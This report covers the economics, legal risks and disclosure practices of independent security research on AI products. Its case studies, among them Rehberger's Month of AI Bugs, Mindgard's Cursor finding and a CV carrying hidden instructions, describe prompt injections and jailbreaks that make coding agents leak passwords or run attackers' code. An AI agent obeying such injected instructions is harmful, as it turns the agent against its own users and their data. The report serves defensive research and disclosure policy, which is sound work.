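# Funding and incentives for public security research on AI products

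## What public security research on AI products is

In public security research on AI products, people outside the company that makes a chatbot, coding agent or other AI software look for security flaws in it, aiming to publish what they find. Researchers had already done the same for ordinary software for decades, and most of the customs and vocabulary come from that work. Those customs are harder to apply to AI products because some of the flaws in these products have no known complete fix.

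An AI product is one in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors, counts as vendors the makers of the underlying models, the makers of applications that run on them, and suppliers of training infrastructure. A shop that only puts a chatbot on its website does not qualify. One product often has several vendors behind it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's model Claude, for example, reaches people both through Anthropic's own website and inside Cursor, another company's code editor. A flaw in the model can therefore affect customers of a company that cannot fix it.

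### Three kinds of flaw

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the conventional code around the model. In December 2025, the security firm Mindgard found one in the programming tool Cursor. When a developer opened a project folder on Windows, Cursor would immediately run any program an attacker had left there, without a click or a warning. That program would have the developer's access to source code and login keys. No AI model was involved, as the security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported, and a very similar weakness had been found in a different programming tool in 2020.

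Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material an AI system reads to make it act against its user's interests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to check whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate adds hidden instructions to approve the application, and the model may follow them. The more a system can do, the more damage an injection can cause, because a successful one lets the attacker use the system's tools, such as those for sending email or running code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks by the person typing the prompt.

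A safeguard failure occurs when a model produces something its vendor meant it to withhold. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Harmful output can also appear without a jailbreak, when an innocent question draws a dangerous or abusive answer. The user is the victim of a typical prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, where any harm falls on someone else. NIST therefore treats "misuse enablement" as a separate goal from stealing data or disrupting a service.

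These categories overlap. An attacker can hide a jailbreak in a document, and a prompt injection can lead to an ordinary data leak. Piao and colleagues, working from the wording of vendors' policies, group prompt injection and jailbreaks as model flaws and class harmful output as a matter of product features. For questions about money, it helps more to ask who gets hurt, because the injured party may want a fix more than the vendor does.

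### Why a patch may not exist

A programmer who learns of a coding error can usually find the faulty lines, change them and send out an update. Sometimes a change in how programs are written removes a whole class of errors. SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, lets text typed into a web form run as a command on the site's database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command.

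Language models do not separate instructions from data. David C explains that a model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight, or filter suspicious phrases, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep rewording a blocked phrase. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He advises limiting the damage instead, by not giving a system that reads email from strangers any powers that one would refuse those strangers.

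That is an argument about how current models work, not a proof, and it applies to the whole class of attack. Vendors do block particular consequences. Cursor, for instance, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The model could presumably still be fooled after the patch, but the attacker would gain less.

Jailbreaks are hard to fix for a related reason. A model learns a wide range of abilities from its training data, and the vendor then trains it further to curb the unwanted ones. The resulting safeguard isn't in any single line of code that the vendor could correct. OpenAI has argued that such flaws don't suit bounty programs because they have no direct fix, and Google has said that a full fix for jailbreaks may not be feasible. Both companies save money if outsiders accept this reasoning, but the British centre, which has no bounty budget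 to protect, reached much the same view of prompt injection. Anthropic is more hopeful and has widened its bounty to cover jailbreaks, on the theory that safeguards improve with attention.

If a vendor has released a model for anyone to download, even a good fix may not help, because people can still use the old copies.

### Where a finding can go

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped finders and vendors handle flaw reports since 1988. It publishes its advice as the *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure). Its *Disclosure Choices* describes options ranging from telling no one to telling everyone everything. Mindgard's finding passed through several of these options.

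Mindgard first reported the flaw privately, emailing Cursor's security address on December 15, 2025, the day it identified the problem. At that point only Mindgard and, in principle, Cursor knew about the flaw, and nobody had paid anyone. Some reports stay private permanently. The vendor fixes the flaw and tells only its customers or no one, sometimes using a non-disclosure agreement to keep the report private. The finder may collect a bounty if the vendor offers one, but outsiders never learn how the vendor behaved.

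Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an announced deadline, so that attackers don't gain an advantage while the vendor works. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into steps. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, which is called triage, and then prepares a remedy. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy, and users install the update. A vendor can complete every step without owing the finder any payment.

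Another firm, Novee, reported a different flaw, which Cursor fixed in February 2026, and the technical details came out on April 28, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026). Users had about two months to update before attackers could read those details.

Cursor's security chief replied to Mindgard's report after a month, saying that an automated step had failed to invite the firm to Cursor's private bounty program, which runs on the platform HackerOne. Mindgard filed the report again, and it was closed the next day as out of scope. When the firm objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on January 20, 2026 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but got no answer.

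On July 14 Mindgard published everything, with no fix available. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* presents this as the only protection left to users. Publishing before a fix, called full disclosure, informs users, rival vendors and attackers at the same time. Nobody pays the finder for it, though a security firm gains publicity. Mindgard published only after seven months, but some researchers publish immediately and never contact the vendor. A researcher can also warn users but withhold the exploit details, meaning information specific enough for a reader to reproduce the attack.

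Cursor answered a day later in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company said the flaw was outside its bug bounty because customers choose which folders to open, and admitted that it had failed to reply to the researcher in time. In August it announced a fix. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the fix, although Cursor may already have been working on it.

Mindgard could have sold the finding instead. Governments buy flaws for espionage and police work, criminals buy them for theft, and brokers resell them. These buyers often pay more than vendors do. A bounty is also a sale in a sense, but the vendor is the only buyer that wants the flaw fixed. The other buyers learn about the flaw while the vendor and its users do not, and their purchase keeps its value only until the flaw is fixed.

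A finder can also stay silent and earn nothing. In a survey of hackers in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Best Practices*, half said they had at some point chosen not to disclose a flaw. Of those, 27% said they had no channel for reporting it and another 27% said the company had been unresponsive before. HackerOne sells such channels, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but Mindgard's experience makes them easy to believe. Silence protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw. By June 2026, before Mindgard had published, another security firm, Cymulate, had reported the same type of flaw in Cursor's command-line tool and in products from GitHub, Google and OpenAI.

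Delaying publication is less useful when a flaw has no fix. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes this distinction in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it adopted in August 2026. It generally gives vendors up to 60 days' private notice of a security flaw that has a feasible technical fix, a category in which it includes the most severe jailbreaks. For most flaws in a model's behavior, it decides case by case whether to give notice at all, partly because the vendor may have no remedy to prepare. People simply post many other jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to reporting channels that even experienced AI researchers struggle to find.

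### Disclosure programs, bug bounties and private testing

A disclosure program is a vendor's published channel and rules for receiving flaw reports, without payment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires federal agencies to have one. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* says the public should learn from it where to send a report, which tests the agency allows on which systems, and what reply to expect. Many programs add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. Researchers receive thanks and public credit. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* compares this arrangement to volunteer work and does not count T-shirts and water bottles as an incentive.

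A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for reports meeting conditions set by whoever runs it. In the government version that CISA (2024) describes, the agency chooses the systems, sets prices by severity and supplies the money, and the bounty closes when the money runs out. Top payouts can be high. OpenAI raised its maximum to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum is for exceptional critical findings, so it is a poor guide to what a typical report earns.

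Cymulate reported much the same flaw to four vendors, and the outcome depended heavily on each vendor's judgment. Only GitHub paid a bounty, and it later downgraded the flaw to low severity. Google agreed that the finding was valid. OpenAI closed its report as not applicable, and Cursor closed its own, saying that an attack would need a malicious file already in place. The Hacker News reported that none of the four had shipped a fix when Cymulate published in June.

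Public research differs from paid private testing in that the researcher set out to publish and remains free to do so. In private testing, a vendor hires a firm to attack its product, agrees the fee in advance and normally keeps the results. Transluce warns that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy when it works with privileged access. Private bounties fall somewhere between, since only invited researchers may take part, sometimes after a background check. Public research can also be paid, as when a bounty hunter earns a good deal and still publishes.

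### The people involved

Independent researchers work for themselves, on their own time. One of them, Johann Rehberger, published a series of findings called Month of AI Bugs in August 2025. Academics draw a salary and need publications, so they may benefit from finding a flaw even if no vendor will pay for it. Security firms such as Mindgard, Novee and Cymulate pay staff to look for flaws, and a striking discovery also advertises what the firm sells.

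Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host programs for vendors and often triage reports. Coordinators such as CERT/CC step in when a vendor does not respond or when one flaw affects many companies. Usually only the vendor can change the product. Longpre and colleagues found that a person who discovers a jailbreak that works on several models generally has to notify each company separately.

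Users range from a single programmer to a company with thousands of staff. They are harmed if an attack succeeds, and they must install the update if there is one. Attackers look for flaws themselves and also read everyone else's published work for free.

Mindgard found the flaw in Cursor and spent seven months chasing the vendor about it, all at its own expense. Cursor's rules did not require it to pay for the report. The work benefited Cursor's users, who number more than seven million by Mindgard's count, though few of them have probably heard of Mindgard. This report covers who pays for this kind of work now and who should.

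## What unpaid research costs the researcher

As a company, Mindgard could treat its seven months of work on the Cursor flaw as a business expense, but an independent researcher has to find the time and money personally. Johann Rehberger's August 2025 series, The Month of AI Bugs, is a useful example because he recorded what he paid to test one product, when he reported its flaws and how the vendor responded.

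### The Month of AI Bugs

The series ran to 29 posts on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. The posts cover about fifteen named products, going by the list in the blog's *Wrap Up*. Most are coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision), such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Most of the attacks used prompt injection and made the agent leak its user's data or run a program the attacker had chosen.

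Rehberger wrote in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025) that the project had taken "many weekends and evenings" over several months, though he did not count the hours. He hoped that developers and testers would learn to spot common mistakes before release, and that users would start asking vendors whether a product could be made secure at all.

One of the products was Devin, Cognition's coding agent, which works on tasks on its own. Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days of access, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. (Cognition has since introduced a cheaper plan.) His attack gave him remote control of the machine Devin worked on, along with any passwords and access keys stored there. His *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, also from Embrace The Red, describes several ways of getting Devin to send those secrets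 to an outsider.

He reported the flaws to Cognition on April 6, 2025, and the company acknowledged the report a few days later. He then asked several times when the company would fix them and whether they could coordinate publication. After more than 120 days he still had no answer, so he published. His posts about Devin mention no payment.

Rehberger wrote that many other vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, though he didn't say which. The titles of all three posts about Amp, another coding agent, include the word "Fixed". But some vendors ignored reports for months, and a few stopped replying.

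Halfway through the month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, noted how many flaws remained open after 90 or 120 days. He thought fixing most of them would make the tools much less useful. An agent that can't read web pages or run commands is safer, but few people would pay for it. That may explain why Cognition didn't fix Devin, but not why it stayed silent. Rehberger had also recommended that Cognition warn customers against connecting Devin to a private network, which would have cost the company very little.

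### A ledger for one finding

The $500 is the only documented sum in this case and probably a small part of the real cost. The ledger below lists estimates of the other costs for a single finding like the first Devin one. It values the researcher's time at $75 an hour, assuming they could earn that much from paid security testing.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the product | $500 | Documented price of 30 days of Devin |
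| Extra model usage and servers | $50 | Assumed |
| Testing | $1,500 | Assumed 20 hours |
| Writing the private report | $450 | Assumed 6 hours |
| Waiting and follow-up questions | $150 | Wait of over 120 days documented; 2 hours of work assumed |
| Account ban | $25 | Assumed 5% chance of losing the $500 subscription |
| Legal risk | $50 | Assumed 1% chance of a $5,000 lawyer's bill |
| Public write-up and video | $600 | Assumed 8 hours |
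| **Total** | **$3,325** | $500 documented, $2,825 assumed |

All but the last item belong to the participation cost, which is everything a researcher must spend or risk before a report can earn anything. Here it totals $2,725. A researcher hoping for a bounty must commit this money and time without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

Labor makes up about four-fifths of the total, so the result depends heavily on the assumed hourly rate. At $25 an hour the finding costs $1,525, and at $150 it costs $6,025. Someone who tests chatbots for fun might count only the $550 in cash.

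Rehberger wrote three posts using his Devin subscription, which brings the access fee down to $167 per post. Testing a product and finding nothing costs about $2,125 on the same assumptions, so a researcher who finds nothing in half the products tested spends roughly $5,450 per finding. Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed. If vendors make their products more secure, researchers will find nothing more often, and each remaining flaw will cost more to find.

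Reporting can also take much longer than six hours. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms ranging from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database run by the research organization MITRE. More fields help the recipient with triage but give the reporter more work, which multiplies when a flaw affects several vendors. They cite their own 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure for the judgment that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. Their FLARE-AI tool produces one standard report that can go to several recipients, which should reduce the work of reporting but can't ensure a reply.

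The $150 for waiting covers only the time spent writing messages. During those four months the researcher has nothing to show in public, and someone else may publish first. Willison notes that another researcher, Elad Beber, independently reported a flaw in an Anthropic file-access tool that was also in Rehberger's series.

The $50 for legal risk may be the most misleading figure in the table. It is an average, which would be useful to an insurer with thousands of clients, but an individual researcher either pays nothing or gets a lawyer's bill larger than all the other costs in the table combined. A lawsuit would cost far more than $5,000.

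### Anti-hacking law, copyright and terms of service

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Many violations are also crimes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that vendors could use the law against researchers who make a model behave in unintended ways, although it acknowledges that applying the law to such attacks is complicated. The paper mentions one vendor that made a similar argument. OpenAI, seeking to have a copyright suit by *The New York Times* dismissed, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

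The risk of prosecution fell in 2022, when the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department defined this as testing or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what one learns mainly to improve security. Rehberger's work on Devin seems to fit this definition well, but a test of whether a chatbot gives racist answers fits it less clearly. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026). The policy also covers only prosecution, so companies can still sue researchers.

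Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software, even if they don't intend to copy them. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and one current exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. In the last round, researchers asked for another that would let them bypass locks to test AI systems for bias, harmful output and other problems of "trustworthiness".

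The Copyright Office denied the researchers' request for an exemption in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the office, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports her view that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the problem. The office also found too little evidence that the law was deterring research, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the office must consult, had supported allowing the research.

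When the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it stated that common AI testing techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201, a clarification that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly requested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats this as good news, and it probably is, because researchers don't need an exemption to type prompts into a chatbot if doing so doesn't bypass an access control. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, that companies had often used the DMCA to retaliate against security researchers.

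As of early December 2026, there is still no exemption for AI trustworthiness research, and the next round of rulemaking has begun. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) proposed renewing every existing exemption until October 2030 except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption appears in the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue. The office has also sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on December 7.

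Perlmutter's point about platform control fairly describes the obstacle researchers run into most often. A vendor can stop someone from testing its product by closing their account, without going to court. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney suspended the most accounts, and it repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Without refunds, repeated bans soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the vendor has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

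Account bans can do more damage than the loss of a subscription, because researchers often need the same account for their other work. The same group reported, from informal conversations with colleagues, that some researchers therefore chose milder topics or shared results only with close contacts. Others preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risk of suspension. The sample was too small and informal to show how common the problem is, and it left out people who had been too worried to start, who were probably the ones the rules deterred most.

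### What a safe harbor covers

The 2024 proposal divided the safe harbor into a legal promise and a technical one. The legal promise would rule out lawsuits against researchers who acted in good faith, avoided harming users, left other people's data alone, and kept a flaw confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. The technical promise would protect the same researchers' accounts. A vendor could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

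Vendors reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers, since both test jailbreaks in much the same way. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on a later judgment of what the person did, so a criminal who broke the rules would not be protected. This works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because a vendor has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening. Approving researchers in advance deals with that problem, but somebody has to pay for the screening, and researchers without connections may again have to wait longest.

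In 2024 Anthropic and Meta both reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers had to rely on the goodwill of the company they were about to criticize. Most vendors' safe harbors at the time covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal.

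On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research, the closest thing to an industry standard. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support a researcher if a third party sues over authorized work. Adoption is voluntary and open to HackerOne's customers.

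The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limitation when a product has more than one vendor. If a company that makes a coding tool adopts the safe harbor but its model supplier does not, a researcher who tests the tool may still be breaking the supplier's terms. HackerOne's announcement also does not include a promise to restore suspended accounts, so much of the technical safe harbor is still missing.

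No company can promise immunity from prosecution, because companies don't decide who is prosecuted. This matters most for research on illegal content, since in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes extortion in all cases. If a researcher and a company disagree about whether the research was done in good faith, HackerOne refers them to common best practices in security research. This is better than letting the company decide, but it provides no independent judge.

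Some vendors also attach conditions to publication. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, Anthropic tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists and not to reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure when the vendor is responsive, but if Cognition had imposed such a rule, Rehberger could have waited indefinitely for a reply.

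In a 2026 interview on the podcast Open Source Security, Ellis said that legal threats were the norm when he started out in the late 1990s but are "definitely not the default thing anymore". They still happen, and his project Disclose.io collects examples. Researchers may try to avoid the risk by staying anonymous, but only 3 of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey accept anonymous reports.

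### What researchers get in return

People do this work anyway, and money is only one of the reasons. Ellis listed five motives, which he credited to the volunteer security group I Am The Cavalry: prestige, profit, protecting people, patriotism and the pleasure of solving puzzles. He has dealt with thousands of researchers through Bugcrowd, so his list deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how common each motive is or how much unpaid work each will support.

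Prestige can be worth money. Josh Bressers, the podcast's host, said that a credit in a security advisory for curl, a data-transfer tool built into many products, would be "huge" for someone looking for a job. Ellis expects such credits to matter more as the job market worsens. Rehberger had talks scheduled at three conferences in August 2025, one of them a keynote. If a researcher's published findings led to a job paying $20,000 a year more (an assumed figure), the first year's raise would cover the cost of six findings in the ledger. But many researchers may compete for the same job, and those who don't get it have still paid for their subscriptions.

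The wish to protect people doesn't depend on winning anything. It seems to have been important to Rehberger, who published advice for users along with his attacks and urged readers to report what they found. It also helps explain why someone would keep writing to a company that had stopped answering. Someone who mainly enjoys the puzzle is satisfied on finding the flaw, and has less reason to fill in forms afterwards. Bressers and Ellis agreed that reporting flaws had always been harder than finding them.

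These motives encourage some kinds of work much more than others. Researchers get attention for a surprising attack on a famous product, but almost none for a careful test that finds nothing or for checking whether last year's fix still works, although customers would benefit from knowing the results. According to the 2024 safe-harbor paper, researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users. This is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it leaves specialized products with less scrutiny, even when they handle medical or financial records. Researchers have even less reason to test these products when they require an expensive subscription.

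Unpaid research is also done mostly by people with spare money and time. A well-paid engineer can spend $500 and a month of evenings testing Devin, but a student or a parent with two jobs probably can't. Their absence affects what gets tested, because people tend to notice problems in the languages and services they use.

Continuous testing is the hardest thing to get from volunteers. Rehberger studied Devin in April 2025 and published his findings in August, warning that Cognition might have added new tools and integrations since his tests. Each addition could bring new flaws, and to check for them he would have to pay for another subscription and give up more evenings. At the end of August he told his readers that he would go back to posting less often.

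## What publishing exploit details does to vendors, users and attackers

Rehberger gave Cognition more than 120 days before he published his attacks on Devin, and Mindgard gave Cursor seven months. During those months, users faced a risk they didn't know about. Once the researchers published, both users and attackers could read about the flaws. Economists have studied this trade-off in ordinary software since the early 2000s. In the best-known model, giving the vendor a deadline is better than keeping a flaw secret or publishing it at once, but the model assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw.

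### Why a vendor fixes flaws too slowly

If an attacker uses a flaw in a coding agent to steal a customer's passwords, the customer bears most of the loss. The vendor may lose some sales, but it has to pay engineers to write and test a fix. The customer's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a related problem called liability dumping, in which companies shift responsibility and costs onto others. Whatever its merits, Cursor's argument that customers choose which folders to open shifted responsibility and costs onto those customers.

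Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled the vendor's decision in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). Someone reports a flaw privately, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC announces that it will publish after T days. The vendor then chooses the day τ on which to release a fix. A quick fix costs more than a slow one, so the cost C(τ) falls as τ rises, while users' losses L(τ, T) grow. The vendor counts only a fraction λ of those losses, so it minimizes

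C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

The best patch date τ for the vendor and its users together minimizes C(τ) + L(τ, T), the vendor's patching cost plus users' losses. The vendor waits longer than that because the share of users' losses it bears, λ, is normally below 1. The coordinator can't change λ, but it can choose the publication date, T. After publication more attackers can use the flaw, so each further day of delay adds more to users' losses, and the vendor bears its share of the increase.

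Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose attacks cost users $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, $10,000 a day once it is public but unfixed, and nothing after the fix. Fixing the flaw on day τ costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by τ, and the vendor also bears a quarter of its users' losses.

| Policy | Fix arrives | Cost of fixing | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
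| No publication before the fix | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Publication on day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Publication on day 30 | Day 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes the fix exactly on day 60. Delaying another day around then would save it about $1,000 in fixing costs, which is more than its $250 share of the daily losses before publication but less than its $2,500 share afterwards. An earlier deadline makes the vendor finish sooner, but still after the details are published, which gives attackers a head start.

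Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. The coordinator can then generally set a shorter deadline, although users who can't protect themselves may be worse off. They found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

The model depends on the vendor expecting at least a little harm from publication. If λ is close to zero, a deadline has no effect. Cognition may have seen its position this way when it didn't answer Rehberger's messages. The ranking in the table also depends on my assumption that attacks increase tenfold after publication.

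 Researchers have tried to measure both how vendors react and how attackers do.

### Patch speed, attacks and share prices

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws and on those that CERT/CC had disclosed. Early publication wasn't random, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves, but the direction fits the model.

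The evidence on attacks is more mixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded traffic to 14 decoy computers called honeypots. Attacks were easy to recognize because the honeypots had no legitimate visitors. The team recorded for 58 days over nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws.

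Arora and colleagues found that, on average, flaws with a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or published ones without a patch. When they accounted for the time since publication and patching, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching one that the public hadn't known about caused a spike in attacks that then faded. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell quickly afterwards.

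That last result supports publishing exploit details, but it rests on few cases. The sample held 38 secret flaws in the first period and only 5 in the last. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization, where attackers are more likely to use a valuable secret flaw than in a random scan of the internet.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited form. Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more potential targets, but their total volume did not change. Users can still lose more from the same number of attacks if they come before the fix. The effect of full disclosure was larger when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. The summer of 2026 was such a period. Epoch AI (2026), a research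 organization, counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organizations in June, more than three times the monthly record before April 2026.

Publication also lowers vendors' share prices. In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal gathered reports of flaws from national newspapers and industry sources and found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its share value on average. A company worth $50 billion would lose $300 million, far more than most fixes cost. A longer version, *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, reports that the fall was larger for severe flaws and when the vendor had no patch ready. The fall was no larger when an outsider had found the flaw than when the vendor had.

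A publicly traded vendor has a reason to finish its patch before publication, but no special reason to fear outside researchers. Flaws that reach national newspapers are unusually newsworthy, so the average effect on share price across all flaws is probably smaller. A vendor without traded shares faces this pressure only indirectly, through customers and investors.

### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

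Faster patches help users only if attackers would otherwise have used the flaw. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether they would have. If a program contains very many flaws, a researcher and an attacker who search it separately will rarely find the same one, so a flaw that the researcher leaves alone may never hurt anybody. Once the researcher reports it, the vendor issues a patch, attackers learn where to look, and users who haven't installed the patch are in more danger than before. Rescorla's earlier work had found that many users still hadn't taken adequate precautions weeks after a warning.

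Finding flaws could be worthwhile if it gradually left fewer to discover. The rate of new discoveries would then fall over time, but Rescorla found no clear decline in the records of several operating systems. He concluded that the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh its drawbacks.

Later researchers tested both parts of the argument. Andy Ozment (2005) found that at least 7.7% of the flaws in a set of Microsoft security bulletins had more than one independent discoverer. RAND, a research institute, studied a private stockpile of flaws and estimated that others independently discover about 5.7% of them a year. *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI and software flaws by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, still uses that estimate. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied public records for browsers and other widely used software and found that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. The higher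 rate makes sense because many people search popular browsers for flaws, while the owner of a stockpile prefers flaws that others are unlikely to notice.

If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the chance during 90 days of private notice is about 1.4%. At 20% a year, it is about 5%. Waiting for a fix was therefore fairly safe on the older evidence, and Rescorla was right that many individual flaws would have stayed unknown for years. But even when the average rate is low, separate teams sometimes find the same flaws. Three teams working independently found Meltdown and Spectre, which affected nearly all modern computer chips.

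Ozment and Schechter (2006) disagreed with Rescorla about whether flaws run out. They followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code declined. OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually carefully, so the result may not apply to other software. Lbath and colleagues consider it an open question whether flaws run out. AI products seem unlikely to run out of flaws at present, because vendors keep adding features and prompt injection has no known complete fix.

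Researchers testing AI products already find the same flaws independently, as Cymulate and Mindgard did, and as Elad Beber and Rehberger did. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but it is to be expected when many people try similar ideas on a few new products.

### Comparing secrecy with publication

A simple formula combines these points. Let *h* be users' daily loss when any attacker can use the flaw, and let *D* be the number of days until a fix. While the flaw is secret, users lose only a fraction *q* of *h* each day, because few attackers find the flaw themselves. After publication, users can avoid a fraction *w* of *h* by taking precautions.

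Loss under secrecy = *q* × *h* × *D* (secret)

Loss under publication = (1 − *w*) × *h* × *D* (public)

For a flaw that the vendor can patch, the table gives *h* as $10,000 and *q* as 10%. Open-ended secrecy costs users 0.1 × $10,000 × 120, or $120,000. Immediate publication brings the fix forward to day 38 but, assuming that precautions avoid 20% of the loss, costs 0.8 × $10,000 × 38, or $304,000. Coordinated disclosure with a 60-day deadline costs $60,000. If the dates stayed the same, immediate publication would cost less than open-ended secrecy once *q* passed about 25%, and less than the 60-day deadline once *q* passed about 51%.

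A prompt injection with no fix gives a different result. The number of days, say 365, is the same whether the exploit details are published or kept secret, so publishing is better only if 1 − *w* is smaller than *q*. Suppose users can avoid 60% of the loss by keeping the agent away from passwords and private files. If *q* is 10%, secrecy costs $365,000 over the year and publishing costs $1.46 million. Publishing becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 40%. If attackers find such injections easily and *q* is 50%, for example, secrecy costs $1.825 million.

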